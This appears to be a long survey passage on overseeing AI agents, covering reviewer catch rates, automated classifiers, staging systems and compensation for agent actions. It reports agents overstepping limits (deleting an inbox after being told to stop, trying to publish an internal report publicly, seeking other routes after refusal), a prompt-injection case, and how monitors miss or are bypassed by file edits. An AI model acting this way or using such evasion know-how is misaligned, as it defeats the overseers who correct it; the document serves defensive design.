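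Standing rules gave the worst protection. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. When an unrequested action came up for approval, they allowed it 66.8% of the time. Overall, 60% of the unrequested actions ran. Yan added some participants to this group later instead of assigning them at random, and the study doesn't establish why participants approved so many of these actions. This suggests that operators should set as many rules as possible to "allow" or "never", and use "ask" only where someone will have a real basis for deciding.

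The information shown in an approval prompt also matters. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note make the agent copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all fine, so the reviewer can discover the problem only by connecting this request with an earlier step.

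In one study, 80 volunteers each reviewed 12 proposed agent actions, half of them unsafe, with one of four displays. The most detailed display quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact call that will run. It then describes the combined effect of the agent's steps in one sentence ("The attachment was built from raw invoice rows") and links that sentence to the recorded steps.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
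|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Original instruction and combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two displays contain the same facts, and the difference between them could be due to chance, because only 20 participants used each. When violations depended on several earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each display.

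A slower prompt can easily be worth the extra time. At $60 an hour, the fullest display costs about $0.28 more per decision than the short description, and it raises the catch rate d from 0.45 to 0.76. With p at 0.002, the fullest display is the better choice for any action with a possible loss above about $460. Catch rates would probably be lower in everyday use, though, because reviewers have good reason to stay alert when half the requests they see are unsafe.

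### How experienced users supervise

People who use an agent a lot seem to move from approving actions to watching the agent work. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Over the same range, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, with a median length of about 45 seconds.)

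Anthropic regards this as a change of strategy and argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters. That is plausible, but interruptions are a weak measure of oversight. Users who approve every action have less need to interrupt, because they can refuse an action instead. In 32% of the interruptions Anthropic sampled, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The data doesn't show how many interruptions prevented harm, or how many came too late.

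Watching an agent prevents harm only if the person can act faster than it does. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. Yan describes how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and kept going after she told it to stop.

People look more critically at plans than at single commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Many of these rejections are probably about preferences rather than safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. Reviewing a plan once also takes less time than reviewing every step. Irreversible steps still need to be checked, since the recipient of an email or the amount of a payment may not be known when the agent writes the plan.

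### Oversight layers

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, use the term oversight layer for a monitor that detects when an agent needs outside intervention, together with an interface for intervening. The monitor works like the fraud detection that freezes a bank account after suspicious payments. The user or a manager might then reject an action, supply missing information, or help an agent that is stuck in a loop. If there are too many alerts for people to handle, a trusted automated system could intervene instead.

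An oversight layer also records who approved an action that later harmed someone, and the share of each agent's actions that were rejected shows which agents are unreliable. Chan and colleagues point out that operators can benefit from an oversight layer even if nobody else adopts one. They also doubt that companies will offer every useful control, because a company that earns money from agents' purchases may not want to make those purchases easy to block.

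Their main worry is that people will ignore alerts that are too frequent or too complicated. The second group in Yan's study shows how this can make a good monitor less effective. The reviewing model flagged all seven unrequested actions and only three of the 11 requested ones, but participants then approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions it had flagged, so the monitor and participants together stopped 54%. When every decision passes through a person, d is the monitor's detection rate multiplied by the share of flagged errors that the person refuses.

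A monitor can instead block actions by itself. Hossain and colleagues built one that records each tool call and tracks which data went into which file. It labels a proposed action as allowed, as a violation, or as unknown when the record is incomplete. The monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When violations and unknowns were both blocked, the share of unsafe effects that occurred fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent, with a small loss of legitimate work.

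When a person approves an agent's action matters as much as how the agent is monitored. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) observe that a checkpoint after a payment or a sent message records consent too late. They examined 63 public papers and documents about agents and found that 37 clearly described how to monitor or trace actions, but only six made clear where the checkpoints were. Some agents may have checkpoints that these sources don't document.

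An oversight layer should hold a risky call until a person answers, and treat silence as a refusal. It should run exactly the call that the person approved and ask again if any argument changes. Some systems also let the reviewer edit a call before approving it, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Correcting one wrong address in an email, for example, is quicker than rejecting the email. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another path after a refusal, so a refusal has to cover the effect and not just one way of achieving it.

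### Automated reviewers

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that checks each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic made auto mode the default for several paid plans in August 2026 and for every plan starting with version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

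One of the mistakes it stopped at Anthropic began when an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive. The agent then tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. A tired reviewer could easily have approved this as another upload.

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an earlier stress test of 128 situations in which it was unclear how far the user's permission extended. In that test, the classifier missed 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked, partly because the agent could get around it by editing files. The table compares the miss rates of several automated reviewers.

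| Reviewer and test | Dangerous or forbidden cases missed |
|---|---|
| Auto mode, clearly dangerous commands (Anthropic) | 11% |
| Auto mode, synthetic attacks by Apollo Research (Anthropic) | 12%, then 7% after improvements |
| Auto mode, ambiguous permissions (BestHub) | 81.0% |
| Monitor that tracks data between files (Hossain and colleagues) | 10.8% |
| Model that sorts tools into categories a user has forbidden (Yan) | 14% |

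An operator can't simply choose one of these numbers as d. Automated reviewers seem good at recognising obvious danger but much worse at judging what a user would have wanted, and the second question is more common in office work. Yan's sorting model also labelled about half of the ten most difficult tools inconsistently across repeated runs.

Anthropic's data from real use also favours auto mode. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is harder to interpret because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because another model graded the harm. In a separate test of prompt injection, none of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded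 with permission checks switched off, so the result is probably due mostly to the models' own resistance to these attacks.

The main objection to automated review is that a similar model may share the agent's mistakes. Suppose a shop owner asks the agent to delete inactive customers, and it deletes everyone who hasn't ordered in 30 days. A reviewer based on the same model may read "inactive" the same way and approve the deletion. Shi and DiFranzo add that the system that acted may also explain and validate its own work. Only four of their 63 sources clearly described an independent validator.

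None of these studies measured how often an agent and its reviewer make the same mistake. The tests mostly used planted commands and synthetic attacks, so they don't show how well a reviewer catches errors that a similar model would make on its own. In Anthropic's experiment, the human testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They should have caught about 16 if their mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's. So people and a model tend to miss the same cases, and two copies of one model probably overlap more.

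An operator can make a reviewer less likely to repeat the agent's mistakes by giving it different information. Hossain and colleagues' monitor uses only the recorded calls, not the agent's account of them. Auto mode checks whether the destination of a code upload is public or private. Ordinary code can check amounts, recipients and dates without misreading them as a model might.

The rule d·p·L > c also shows when a person should check an action after an automated reviewer has. If the reviewer catches 89% of errors, the chance of an error in the $5,000 email falls from 0.002 to 0.00022. A careful person who catches 80% of the remaining errors still prevents an average loss of $0.88, for a check that costs $0.50. A hurried person prevents an average loss of about $0.05. People should therefore see only the few actions where an error would be expensive and the cases the reviewer can't decide.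 Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Operators can measure d for their own human and automated reviewers by copying Anthropic's method. They can occasionally insert a known bad request into the queue, make sure it can't run, and record which reviewers approve it. The agent's own past mistakes make the best test cases because they include the misreadings that a similar model is likely to share.

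### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, ignore or override that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

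High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, so an agent that screens job applicants would probably qualify, while the shop's assistant probably wouldn't. The EU has postponed these duties through an amendment described in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

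The Act requires human oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. It doesn't require a person to approve every action, and it sets no minimum share of dangerous requests that reviewers must catch. But a company whose reviewers approve 19 out of 20 dangerous requests would struggle to argue that its oversight is effective.

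## Holding effects back until a task has been checked

An approval prompt shows a reviewer one call, but some harm comes only from a combination of calls. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that investigates an outage. The agent reads the application logs, which happen to contain an API key, runs commands to summarise the errors, writes a note on how to fix them, and posts a message to the on-call team's Slack channel. Reading the logs is necessary, summarising them is routine, and the team expects a message. But if the key ends up in the summary, everyone in the channel can see it.

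A reviewer who sees only the Slack call can't reliably prevent this. If the agent has encoded or reformatted the log lines, the key may no longer look like a key, and the message looks the same as one built from harmless lines. Chen and colleagues point out that no check can separate two cases when its input is the same in both. Here the cases differ in an earlier step, as they did with report.csv in the previous section.

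Staging means holding effects back until a person or a program has checked them as a group. This is different from a staging environment like the one at PocketOS. A commit then makes the changes permanent or visible to others. If the check fails, the operator discards them before anyone outside has seen them.

Staging also reduces the need to choose between checking proposals and checking results, because the reviewer can look at the result while it can still be cancelled.

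### Dry runs, drafts and previews

In a dry run, a command or API reports what it would do without doing it. Patil and colleagues mention that Amazon's cloud services and Kubernetes, a system for running programs on many servers, already offer this. In the shop's address cleanup, a dry run could list the 400 old and new addresses side by side, and the owner would notice the missing apartment numbers before any customer's record changed.

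However, a dry run can predict a command's effects wrongly, because it usually runs separate code that skips the real work. In *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues compared the dry runs of five commands with the commands' actual effects. Four were accurate, apart from a difference in how one described a renamed file. The dry run of rsync, a program for copying files, left some effects out of its log file. Other commands have no dry run, including find, which people often use to delete files in bulk.

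For email, the simplest form of staging is a draft. The operator gives the assistant a credential that lets it save drafts but not send them, and a person reads each draft and presses Send. This works well for the quarterly figures but poorly for hundreds of routine replies a day, which would tire the reviewer just as approval prompts do.

### Keeping a database transaction open

A database transaction is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. Until a program commits the transaction, it can read its own changes, but other users normally still see the old data. Before committing, the program can cancel all the changes with a single command.

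GoEx can run an agent's database query inside a transaction that stays open until the user decides to commit or undo it, a method Patil and colleagues call versioning. GoEx's alternative, reversal, makes the change at once and relies on a model to write a second query that undoes it. Versioning is safer because the database restores the old values itself, but it can make other users wait until the user decides.

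If the assistant corrects the 400 addresses at 11:50 and the transaction stays open until the owner reviews them at 1:00, most databases will prevent anyone else from changing those rows for 70 minutes. A customer who tries to enter a new address during that time gets an error or a page that hangs. Open transactions are better for checks that take seconds, such as using code to confirm that exactly 400 rows changed and that no apartment number disappeared. For a slower review, the shop can save the proposed changes in a separate table and apply them in a short transaction after the owner approves them.

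The tool also has to leave the transaction open, which the SQLite tool that Waghmare and Sufi tested doesn't do. And a transaction covers only the database, so rolling it back doesn't undo an email that the agent has already sent.

Keeping old versions of everything takes a lot of resources, so Patil and colleagues suggest grouping actions and treating each commit as a checkpoint. The user can then return to any checkpoint, but not to the states between checkpoints. They also suggest letting users require atomicity for a task, meaning that if one step fails, the system returns to its state before the first step.

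### Shadow copies of files

Lamprou and colleagues built try, a program that does something similar for files. The user types "try" in front of a command, and the command runs as usual, except that its changes don't reach the real files.

In one example, a language model writes a script to clean up the folder that contains it. When a user starts the script from certain other folders, one expression goes wrong and the script deletes everything the user is allowed to delete. The error is hard to see in the code. Running the script under `try` leaves the real folders in place and shows the user a list of changes, beginning with /home and /etc marked as deleted. The user can then choose whether to apply the changes.

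The tool `try` holds back a command's changes by placing a layer over the file system. The command reads the real files through the layer, but anything it writes goes into a separate folder, and deleting a file adds a marker that hides the original. When the command finishes, the user can apply all, some or none of the changes. A later command can run on top of an earlier layer, so an agent can compile a program and test it before anyone applies the changes from either step.

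Unlike a dry run, `try` reports what the command actually did. Commands took 1.1 to 1.9 times as long with `try` as without it on five scripts typical of those that models write. `try` took 0.26 seconds on average, compared with 0.03 for built-in dry runs, but the difference hardly matters to someone who then has to read the report.

Several students ran whole agent sessions inside `try` and inspected the changes before applying them. The program held back changes to local files, but requests to websites, email and messaging services went out immediately. It can block network access, but it can't hold a message and send it later. Lamprou and colleagues designed it to guard against accidents, so it doesn't protect against malicious code written to get around it. Applying only some changes can also cause problems, for example if the user accepts a new file but rejects the folder it belongs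 in. `try` warns the user in such cases.

Long lists of changes are also hard to review. An add-on uses a language model to summarise them, with the most important first, but the user then depends on the model to flag the one deletion that matters.

YoloFS, the system described in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, builds staging into the file system and gives the agent access to the record of changes. It takes snapshots between commands, so the agent can see what a command did and undo it. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents found and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the damage looked to the agent like part of the job. YoloFS still held these changes for the user to review, but that helps only if the user notices the damage. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time with or without YoloFS, and they interrupted the user less often with it,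 which is an advantage over approval rules that reduce risk by interrupting more.

Shadow copies hold back changes to files, but they don't stop a program from reading secrets. In an example from the same paper, an agent builds a project with a malicious component that reads the user's SSH key (a login secret for other computers) and changes the command-line settings. The shadow copy holds back the new settings, but if the network is open, the component may already have sent the key to an attacker's server. YoloFS therefore asks the user before it allows sensitive reads.

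### An outbox for messages

An agent can't try out a message on a private copy of Slack, so the program around it has to hold the message in a queue. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes such a queue in Agentic Workflows, a product for running agents on software projects. The agent can read from GitHub, but its requests to post a comment, open an issue or propose a code change go into the queue.

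Once the agent has exited, ordinary code checks the buffer. It removes any kind of update that the workflow's author hasn't allowed and enforces numerical limits, such as three proposed code changes per run. It also filters the content, for example by deleting web addresses and secrets. A separate job scans for signs of prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code, according to GitHub's *Threat Detection*. A later stage carries out the updates that pass.

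The agent has already stopped by then, so it can't look for a way around a refusal. But it also can't use the result of anything it has queued. GitHub gives no figures on how many harmful updates these checks catch.

The checks described in March 2026 examined the updates themselves, and GitHub planned to later add rules based on whether material is public or private. A filter that recognises the usual format of an API key would stop a message containing the key in plain text but miss a disguised key, because it has no record that the message came from a secret log.

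### How Cordon checks a whole task

Cordon adds this missing information by recording which result came from which. It combines this record with a shadow copy and an outbox, and treats the whole task as one transaction.

1. **Prepare.** Cordon intercepts each tool call. It makes file changes in a shadow copy that the agent's later steps can read, and puts messages and other external actions in the outbox.
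2. **Validate.** When the agent is ready to commit, Cordon checks all changes and pending messages together against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the operator's policy.
3. **Commit or abort.** If the check succeeds, Cordon copies the changes to the real files and releases the approved messages. Otherwise, it discards the changes and cancels the messages. If one action needs a person's approval, Cordon holds that action and asks about it alone.

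Chen and colleagues call this record lineage. Cordon gives each result an identifier and adds a link whenever a later step uses that result. In the outage example, links lead from the log to the summary to the Slack message. The log contains a secret, and one of Cordon's rules forbids any path from a secret to an unauthorised destination, so Cordon can block the message even if nothing in it looks like a key. Another rule prevents untrusted text from leading to a change in a sensitive file unless the policy allows it.

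Such links are hard to identify because anything the model writes after reading the log could draw on it. If every later message counts as derived from the log, Cordon will interrupt harmless work, much like Waghmare and Sufi's session guard. If only direct uses count, the model can repeat the key without leaving a link. Chen and colleagues don't report how often their record misses a link or adds a false one.

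Cordon's rules are also about permission and secrecy, so a summary that blames the wrong server would pass. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes a stricter definition, under which a task commits only if it also meets the conditions for success. Those conditions are easy to write for a refund, where code can compare the amount with the price of the order, and much harder to write for a report.

### What Cordon's tests show

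Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each contained a risky effect. Without protection, the agent committed the violation in all 45. Cordon stopped all 45 violations, while imitations of existing defences stopped 14, missed 26, and detected five only after the commit.

The workflows come from a grid of nine kinds of defence and five kinds of risk, with one case for each combination. The defences include prompt filters, sandbox rules, output filters and monitors that review a run afterward. The risks are writing to sensitive files, writing to them through a command, sending out secrets, uploading material derived from secrets, and deleting many files at once. Each imitation faced only the five cases in its row. The 14 is therefore the total for nine defences each working alone, and an operator who combines several would probably stop more.

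Cordon's perfect score is also less impressive than it looks, because the tests define a violation by the same rules that Cordon enforces. The score mainly shows that the program applies its own rules correctly, and it provides little evidence about harm that the rules don't cover. Even if the 45 cases were a random sample of real risks, the true miss rate could be as high as 6.7%, by the rule of thumb for tests without a failure.

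In some of the cases, a single command causes the harm. In one that the paper describes in detail, a routine-looking helper command adds data to an SSH configuration file. In another, a cleanup command deletes far too many files. A list of the command's file changes, like the one `try` produces, would have revealed the harm in both. The best evidence for lineage comes from the cases about derived secrets, but there are only nine.

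The paper reports that Cordon reduced average task time by 24.6% to 27.9%, which is surprising for a system that adds work to every call. Those figures exclude the time spent waiting for approval, which the table includes.

| Mode | Average time per task | Model calls | Approval requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 25.55 s | 162 | 0 |
| Cordon, all requests approved | 31.35 s | 119 | 45 |
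| Cordon, risky requests rejected | 23.64 s | 125 | 36 |
| Cordon, some approved and some rejected | 31.12 s | 127 | 40 |

With approvals included, Cordon was 7.5% faster when it rejected risky requests and about 22% slower in the other two modes. Chen and colleagues attribute the savings to Cordon cutting risky runs short, whereas the unprotected agent went on to build and run its harmful command. This fits the rejected requests best, but it is less clear why the agent made the fewest model calls when every request was approved.

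Every task in this test was risky, so an operator whose tasks are mostly harmless would save little by stopping them early. Cordon's own work would still add time, and in the test it took 22% to 23% of the measured time, excluding approvals. The approvals were also quick, at about 12 or 13 seconds each by subtraction, less than reviewers typically needed in Hossain and colleagues' study.

On harmless tasks, Cordon did about as well as the unprotected agent. It scored 90.0% on part of τ-bench, against 87.5% for the unprotected agent, and both scored 100% on part of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Cordon therefore doesn't seem to stop the agent from completing ordinary tasks, but the paper doesn't report how long these runs took or how many approvals they required. All the tests used the same model and agent program.

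When a task was aborted, Cordon discarded its staged changes in about four milliseconds, and the agent could continue correctly in all 15 trials. The usual Git commands for resetting a project left behind a median of 73 differences, because they ignore files that nobody has added to Git.

These results apply only to calls that pass through Cordon and have effects it can observe. A plugin that contacts a service on its own bypasses both the outbox and the record.

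### What staging costs

Some tasks can't continue without a real reply. An agent booking a trip, for example, must check that the hotel has a room before it pays for the flight, and it can't do that while the hotel request is held in a queue. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes the hotel, flight and car reservations immediately, since it can cancel them later, perhaps for a fee. The system holds the confirmation email and gives the agent an artificial reply saying that the message is queued. If the flight booking fails, the system cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

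The researchers tested Atomix with 500 emails that should not have been sent, because something had gone wrong earlier in the task. Without protection, all 500 were sent. A system that acts first and compensates later sent 400, since emails can't be taken back. Atomix sent none of them, and it delivered all 500 emails in a matching set that should have been sent. Two older mechanisms did just as well after the researchers adapted them to the email tool, so the result supports holding emails in general more than it supports Atomix.

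The design depends on correct labels. When the researchers gave the email tool the wrong label, 300 of the 500 emails were sent instead of being held back. Sufi's review of the reversibility labels suggests that such mislabeling could easily happen in practice.

Effects are harder to hold back in an email negotiation, because the agent has to send one message to get the answer it needs to write the next. The operator can only divide such a task into parts and commit each part separately. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend limiting each transaction to effects that have to succeed or fail together.

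Held changes can also become outdated. Suppose the shop's assistant queues an $80 refund at noon and the program releases it at five. If a colleague has refunded the order in the meantime, the shop pays twice. A version check prevents this by blocking the refund if anything in the customer's record has changed, but it also blocks refunds that are still correct, such as when the customer has only corrected a phone number.

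*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared several such checks on a real database while a second program changed the data. Blocking after any change in the whole system stopped every action that was still safe. A version check stopped 80% of them, because 80% of the harmless changes touched the record being checked. The best method was to check the conditions that make the action safe, such as "this order has no refund yet". It stopped no safe actions and let through no unsafe ones that the conditions covered, but all five hazards tested outside those conditions got through.

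The program has to check the conditions in the same database command that makes the change. When Zheng and colleagues had it check first and write afterward, and timed another change to fall in between, 45.5% of the writes were unsafe, the same as with no check. The program should also record the version number itself. When it relied on the number that the model had copied into its request, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write, mostly with models that often copied the wrong number. The models were small, and larger ones might copy more reliably, but there is no reason to depend on that.

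A held code change can be outdated even if nobody else has touched the same lines. One agent might rename a function while another adds a call to the old name elsewhere in the file. *Aegis OS* (2026) describes a system that first merges newer changes into the agent's shadow copy and stops if two edits conflict. Otherwise, it can compile the merged version, which reveals the missing function before any real file changes.

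A delay in one task can hold up others. Atomix makes a task wait for earlier work on the same data, so an agent that hangs delays the tasks behind it until a time limit expires. This problem becomes more serious as the number of agents grows.

Staging also doesn't remove the need for reviewers. If a person checked every run before the commit, 10,000 runs a day would still require 10,000 reviews, and each would cover more than a request to approve a single action. Ordinary code has to make most commit decisions and pass only the exceptions to people.

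Many services offer no preview. An outbox can hold a call to such a service, but the operator finds out whether the call works only when the outbox releases it. If the customer's card has expired, the payment fails after the whole task has passed its check. The program should first release the calls that are most likely to fail and send irreversible messages last, so that no customer gets a confirmation for a payment that didn't go through.

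Even so, a task with two held emails can end up half done, because the second may fail to send after the first has gone out. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that no program outside the services can prevent this.

### What service providers could add

Patil and colleagues want providers to extend dry runs so that they preview the result of a call as well as predict whether it will succeed. A calendar service, for instance, could show the moved meeting and the guests who would get an email about it. Only the provider can do this well, since the operator often doesn't know which notifications a call triggers.

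A preview would be more useful if the service guaranteed that the commit matches it. The service could return a number with each preview and accept a commit with that number only if the relevant facts hadn't changed. Parts of this already exist. Web services can let a client attach a version number to a request, so that the request fails if someone has changed the item since. Amazon's DynamoDB database accepts conditions on the data itself, so a harmless change need not block the action.

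Providers could also split an action into a reservation and a confirmation. An agent could then reserve a flight, a room and a car without buying anything, and confirm all three once it knows all are available. A confirmation can still fail, but this is less likely after the provider has accepted the reservation.

Another proposal by Patil and colleagues is that services declare how their calls can be combined. They name three properties from mathematics:

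- Calls are commutative if their order doesn't matter. Adding $5 and then $10 to a customer's credit gives the same total as the reverse. Setting a price to $20 and then raising it by 10% gives $22, but in the reverse order the price ends up at $20.
- Calls are associative if it doesn't matter how a program groups them.
- A call is distributive if applying it to a whole batch has the same effect as applying it to each item.

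With this information, a program could hold back a doubtful call, let later calls go ahead if they commute with it, and choose sensible checkpoints. None of MCP's four hints covers these properties, and the GoEx paper doesn't specify a format for them.

The declarations would need conditions too. Two withdrawals from an account can go in either order if the balance covers both, but if it covers only one, the order determines which fails. A yes or no for each pair of tools would therefore sometimes be wrong, and a program that relied on it could release calls in an order that nobody had checked.

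## Undoing and repairing actions that have taken effect

An agent's program can't delay every effect, because the agent sometimes needs a real confirmation before it can take the next step. Suppose an agent books a $400 flight and then a $300 hotel room for a business trip through a travel site, and the site confirms both. The agent then sends the $700 payment, but the request times out, meaning that the program stops waiting after 30 seconds without a reply.

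The traveller now has two bookings and may or may not have paid for them. If the trip can't go ahead, the program has to cancel the bookings. It also has to find out whether the payment went through, because that determines how to repair the task.

### Compensating in reverse order

If all three steps had changed one database, a single command could roll them back. But the airline, the hotel and the payment service each keep their own records, and no outside program can restore them all. It can only compensate for each step with a new action, such as a cancellation.

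In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga, a way to organise compensations. A saga divides a long task into steps T₁ to Tₙ, each of which takes effect on its own, and pairs every step Tᵢ with a compensation Cᵢ. If step Tⱼ fails, the program runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order, from Cⱼ₋₁ back to C₁. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to agents.

| Step | Action | Compensation |
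|---|---|---|
| T₁ | Book the flight | C₁: cancel it for a $50 fee |
| T₂ | Book the hotel room | C₂: cancel it, free until Friday |
| T₃ | Pay $700 | C₃: request a refund |

If the payment service declines the card, T₃ has definitely failed and there is no payment to refund. The program cancels the hotel and then the flight.

The order in which steps are undone matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. Suppose the hotel gave a discount to passengers of a partner airline. If the program cancelled the flight first, the hotel could withdraw the discount or charge a penalty before the program cancelled the room.

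When a step fails, the steps that don't depend on it can stay in place. Chang and Geng's system records which bookings in a trip depend on which others, and after a failure it replans only the affected part. If the hotel were full, for example, the agent could look for another one and keep the flight.

Even when both cancellations succeed, they do not fully restore the original situation. The traveller owes $50. A colleague who received the itinerary may have bought a ticket for the same flight, and the $400 fare may have sold out by the time the agent tries again. If the traveller has since added a second guest to the hotel booking, the cancellation removes that guest too. This is another case of the later-writer problem.

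Outsiders can also see the bookings before the program cancels them. For instance, nobody else can buy the seat while the saga runs. Mohammadi and colleagues point this out about Atomix, their system for holding emails until a task is complete.

A compensation can fail like any other request. The hotel's website may be down, or the program may not reach it until Saturday. Atomix therefore labels the result of every abandoned task. A result is clean if all the compensations worked, leaked if an irreversible action took effect before the program abandoned the task, and unresolved if something else remains, such as a fee or a failed cancellation. The cancelled trip is unresolved because of the $50 fee. An operator should keep these labels, since a log that records only "rolled back" would omit the fee.

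### How GoEx finds an undo action

To compensate for a call, a program must identify another call that offsets it and the arguments to use. When a user asks GoEx to undo a request to a web service, GoEx first searches a table of known calls and their undo calls. If the table has no entry, a model writes the undo call. GoEx then records whether it worked, for use in later requests.

A function's name isn't always enough to identify the right undo. Patil and colleagues give the example of Slack, where the obvious way to reverse sending a message is to delete it, but the delete function may take the number of messages as an argument. An agent that sent one message and then deleted the last three would destroy two it didn't write. Developers can therefore decide for each service how closely a call has to match an entry in the table.

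For files and databases, GoEx can test a model-written undo procedure in a container before relying on it. For files, it copies the folder into the container, runs the action and then the undo on the copy, and compares the result with the original. Copying a whole database would take too long, so the model writes a very small version from the schema (the description of the tables and their columns), and GoEx runs the test on that. The user sees the outcome before deciding whether to keep the change.

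The file test is more convincing than the database test because it uses the real contents instead of data the model wrote. Suppose an agent cuts every price above $100 by 10%, and the model's undo divides every price above $100 by 0.9. The undo passes on a test database with products at $50 and $200, because the $200 product falls to $180 and returns to $200. But a real product at $105 falls to $94.50, and the undo skips it because its price is no longer above $100. The model wrote the action, the undo and the test data, so it could easily overlook the same case in all three.

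Neither test helps with the trip, because a container can't include the airline's booking system. Patil and colleagues concede that a model-written undo for a web service comes with no guarantees. They accept that the model may be "wrong at most once", since the table will record the failure.

This rule is acceptable for a message in a team channel, where a failed undo usually causes mild embarrassment, but it is a poor one for a $700 trip. "Once" applies to each kind of call, so an operator with 50 tools could see 50 first failures. If 200 agents make the same new kind of booking before anyone tries to cancel one, all 200 bookings depend on an undo that nobody has tested.

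An undo that worked once also may not work the next time, since free cancellation periods expire. The entry for a booking therefore needs the cancellation deadline and fee as well as the name of the function that cancels it.

GoEx has a stricter mode that suits costly actions better. Developers fill in the table themselves, and the agent can use only the functions they have declared reversible. Developers should test each pair in the provider's test environment, if there is one, and check both the fee and the final status of the booking.

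### Who supplies the compensation

In SagaLLM, a model defines the compensations while it plans the task. For a trip, the user first approves an itinerary. Before booking anything, the system turns the itinerary into a saga that pairs every booking with a cancellation, so the user can see the cancellation terms in advance. The system stores confirmation numbers, prices and deadlines outside the model's input, so a later cancellation doesn't depend on the model reproducing them.

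Chang and Geng's experiments are about scheduling, so they provide little evidence about cancelling real bookings, such as whether a hotel would accept a cancellation. In one experiment, a family plans a Thanksgiving dinner and learns that a flight will land three hours late. Claude 3.7, one of four models tested in March 2025, produced a new schedule that left the turkey unattended in the oven, allowed 30 minutes for a one-hour drive and moved dinner past its deadline. SagaLLM stores such constraints separately and has other agents with very short inputs check the new plan, which may well help with replanning.

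Atomix relies on the developer who connects a tool to supply its compensation, an action that undoes or repairs the tool's effect. If the program abandons the task, Atomix runs the compensations in reverse order of dependency. Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on retail tasks from τ-bench with GPT-4.1. In the hardest version, each call had a 30% chance of a fault, which they describe as a stress test and not an estimate of real failure rates. Faults occurred before a call took effect, afterward, or during a compensation.

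Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks (57%) without leaving duplicate effects or failed compensations behind. Six other methods, including a plain saga, completed between 0% and 7%. However, a seventh completed 16 tasks by restoring the agent to a saved checkpoint and continuing from there, so this experiment doesn't show that compensation was necessary. The researchers built all the competing methods as imitations of existing techniques. Atomix helped most when an action had taken effect but the reply was lost. A lost reply is also one possible explanation for the missing payment confirmation.

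*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an add-on for existing agent programs that records every tool call in a log outside the model. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the error looks temporary, then asks a model for an alternative tool. If neither works, RAC compensates for everything the agent has done, starting with the latest step, and adds a summary of these events to the agent's input.

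RAC accepts compensations from the application's developer or from an annotation that a tool's developer adds to its MCP description. For example, the annotation for "book_flight" can name "cancel_flight". RAC queries a model only if it finds neither. The annotation is the most practical of the three sources for an operator with many tools, because the tool's developer, who knows the tool best, has to write it only once. Perera and colleagues added this annotation as an extension to MCP, and it is not one of MCP's four standard hints.

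If RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues defend this with the example of a print command, which has no "unprint". Raising an error every time would interrupt a lot of harmless work. But if an agent has emailed the itinerary to a client, RAC could cancel the hotel and the flight and then treat the rollback as complete, even though the client still has the email. Waghmare and Sufi's registry is safer because it treats an unclassified tool as irreversible. An operator who uses RAC should list the tools known to be harmless and have the program report any other call that it couldn't compensate.

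| System | Who supplies the compensation | When it runs | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoEx | A developer, otherwise a model | When the user asks for an undo | Nothing reported |
| SagaLLM | A model, while planning | When a step or a check fails | Whether schedules met their constraints |
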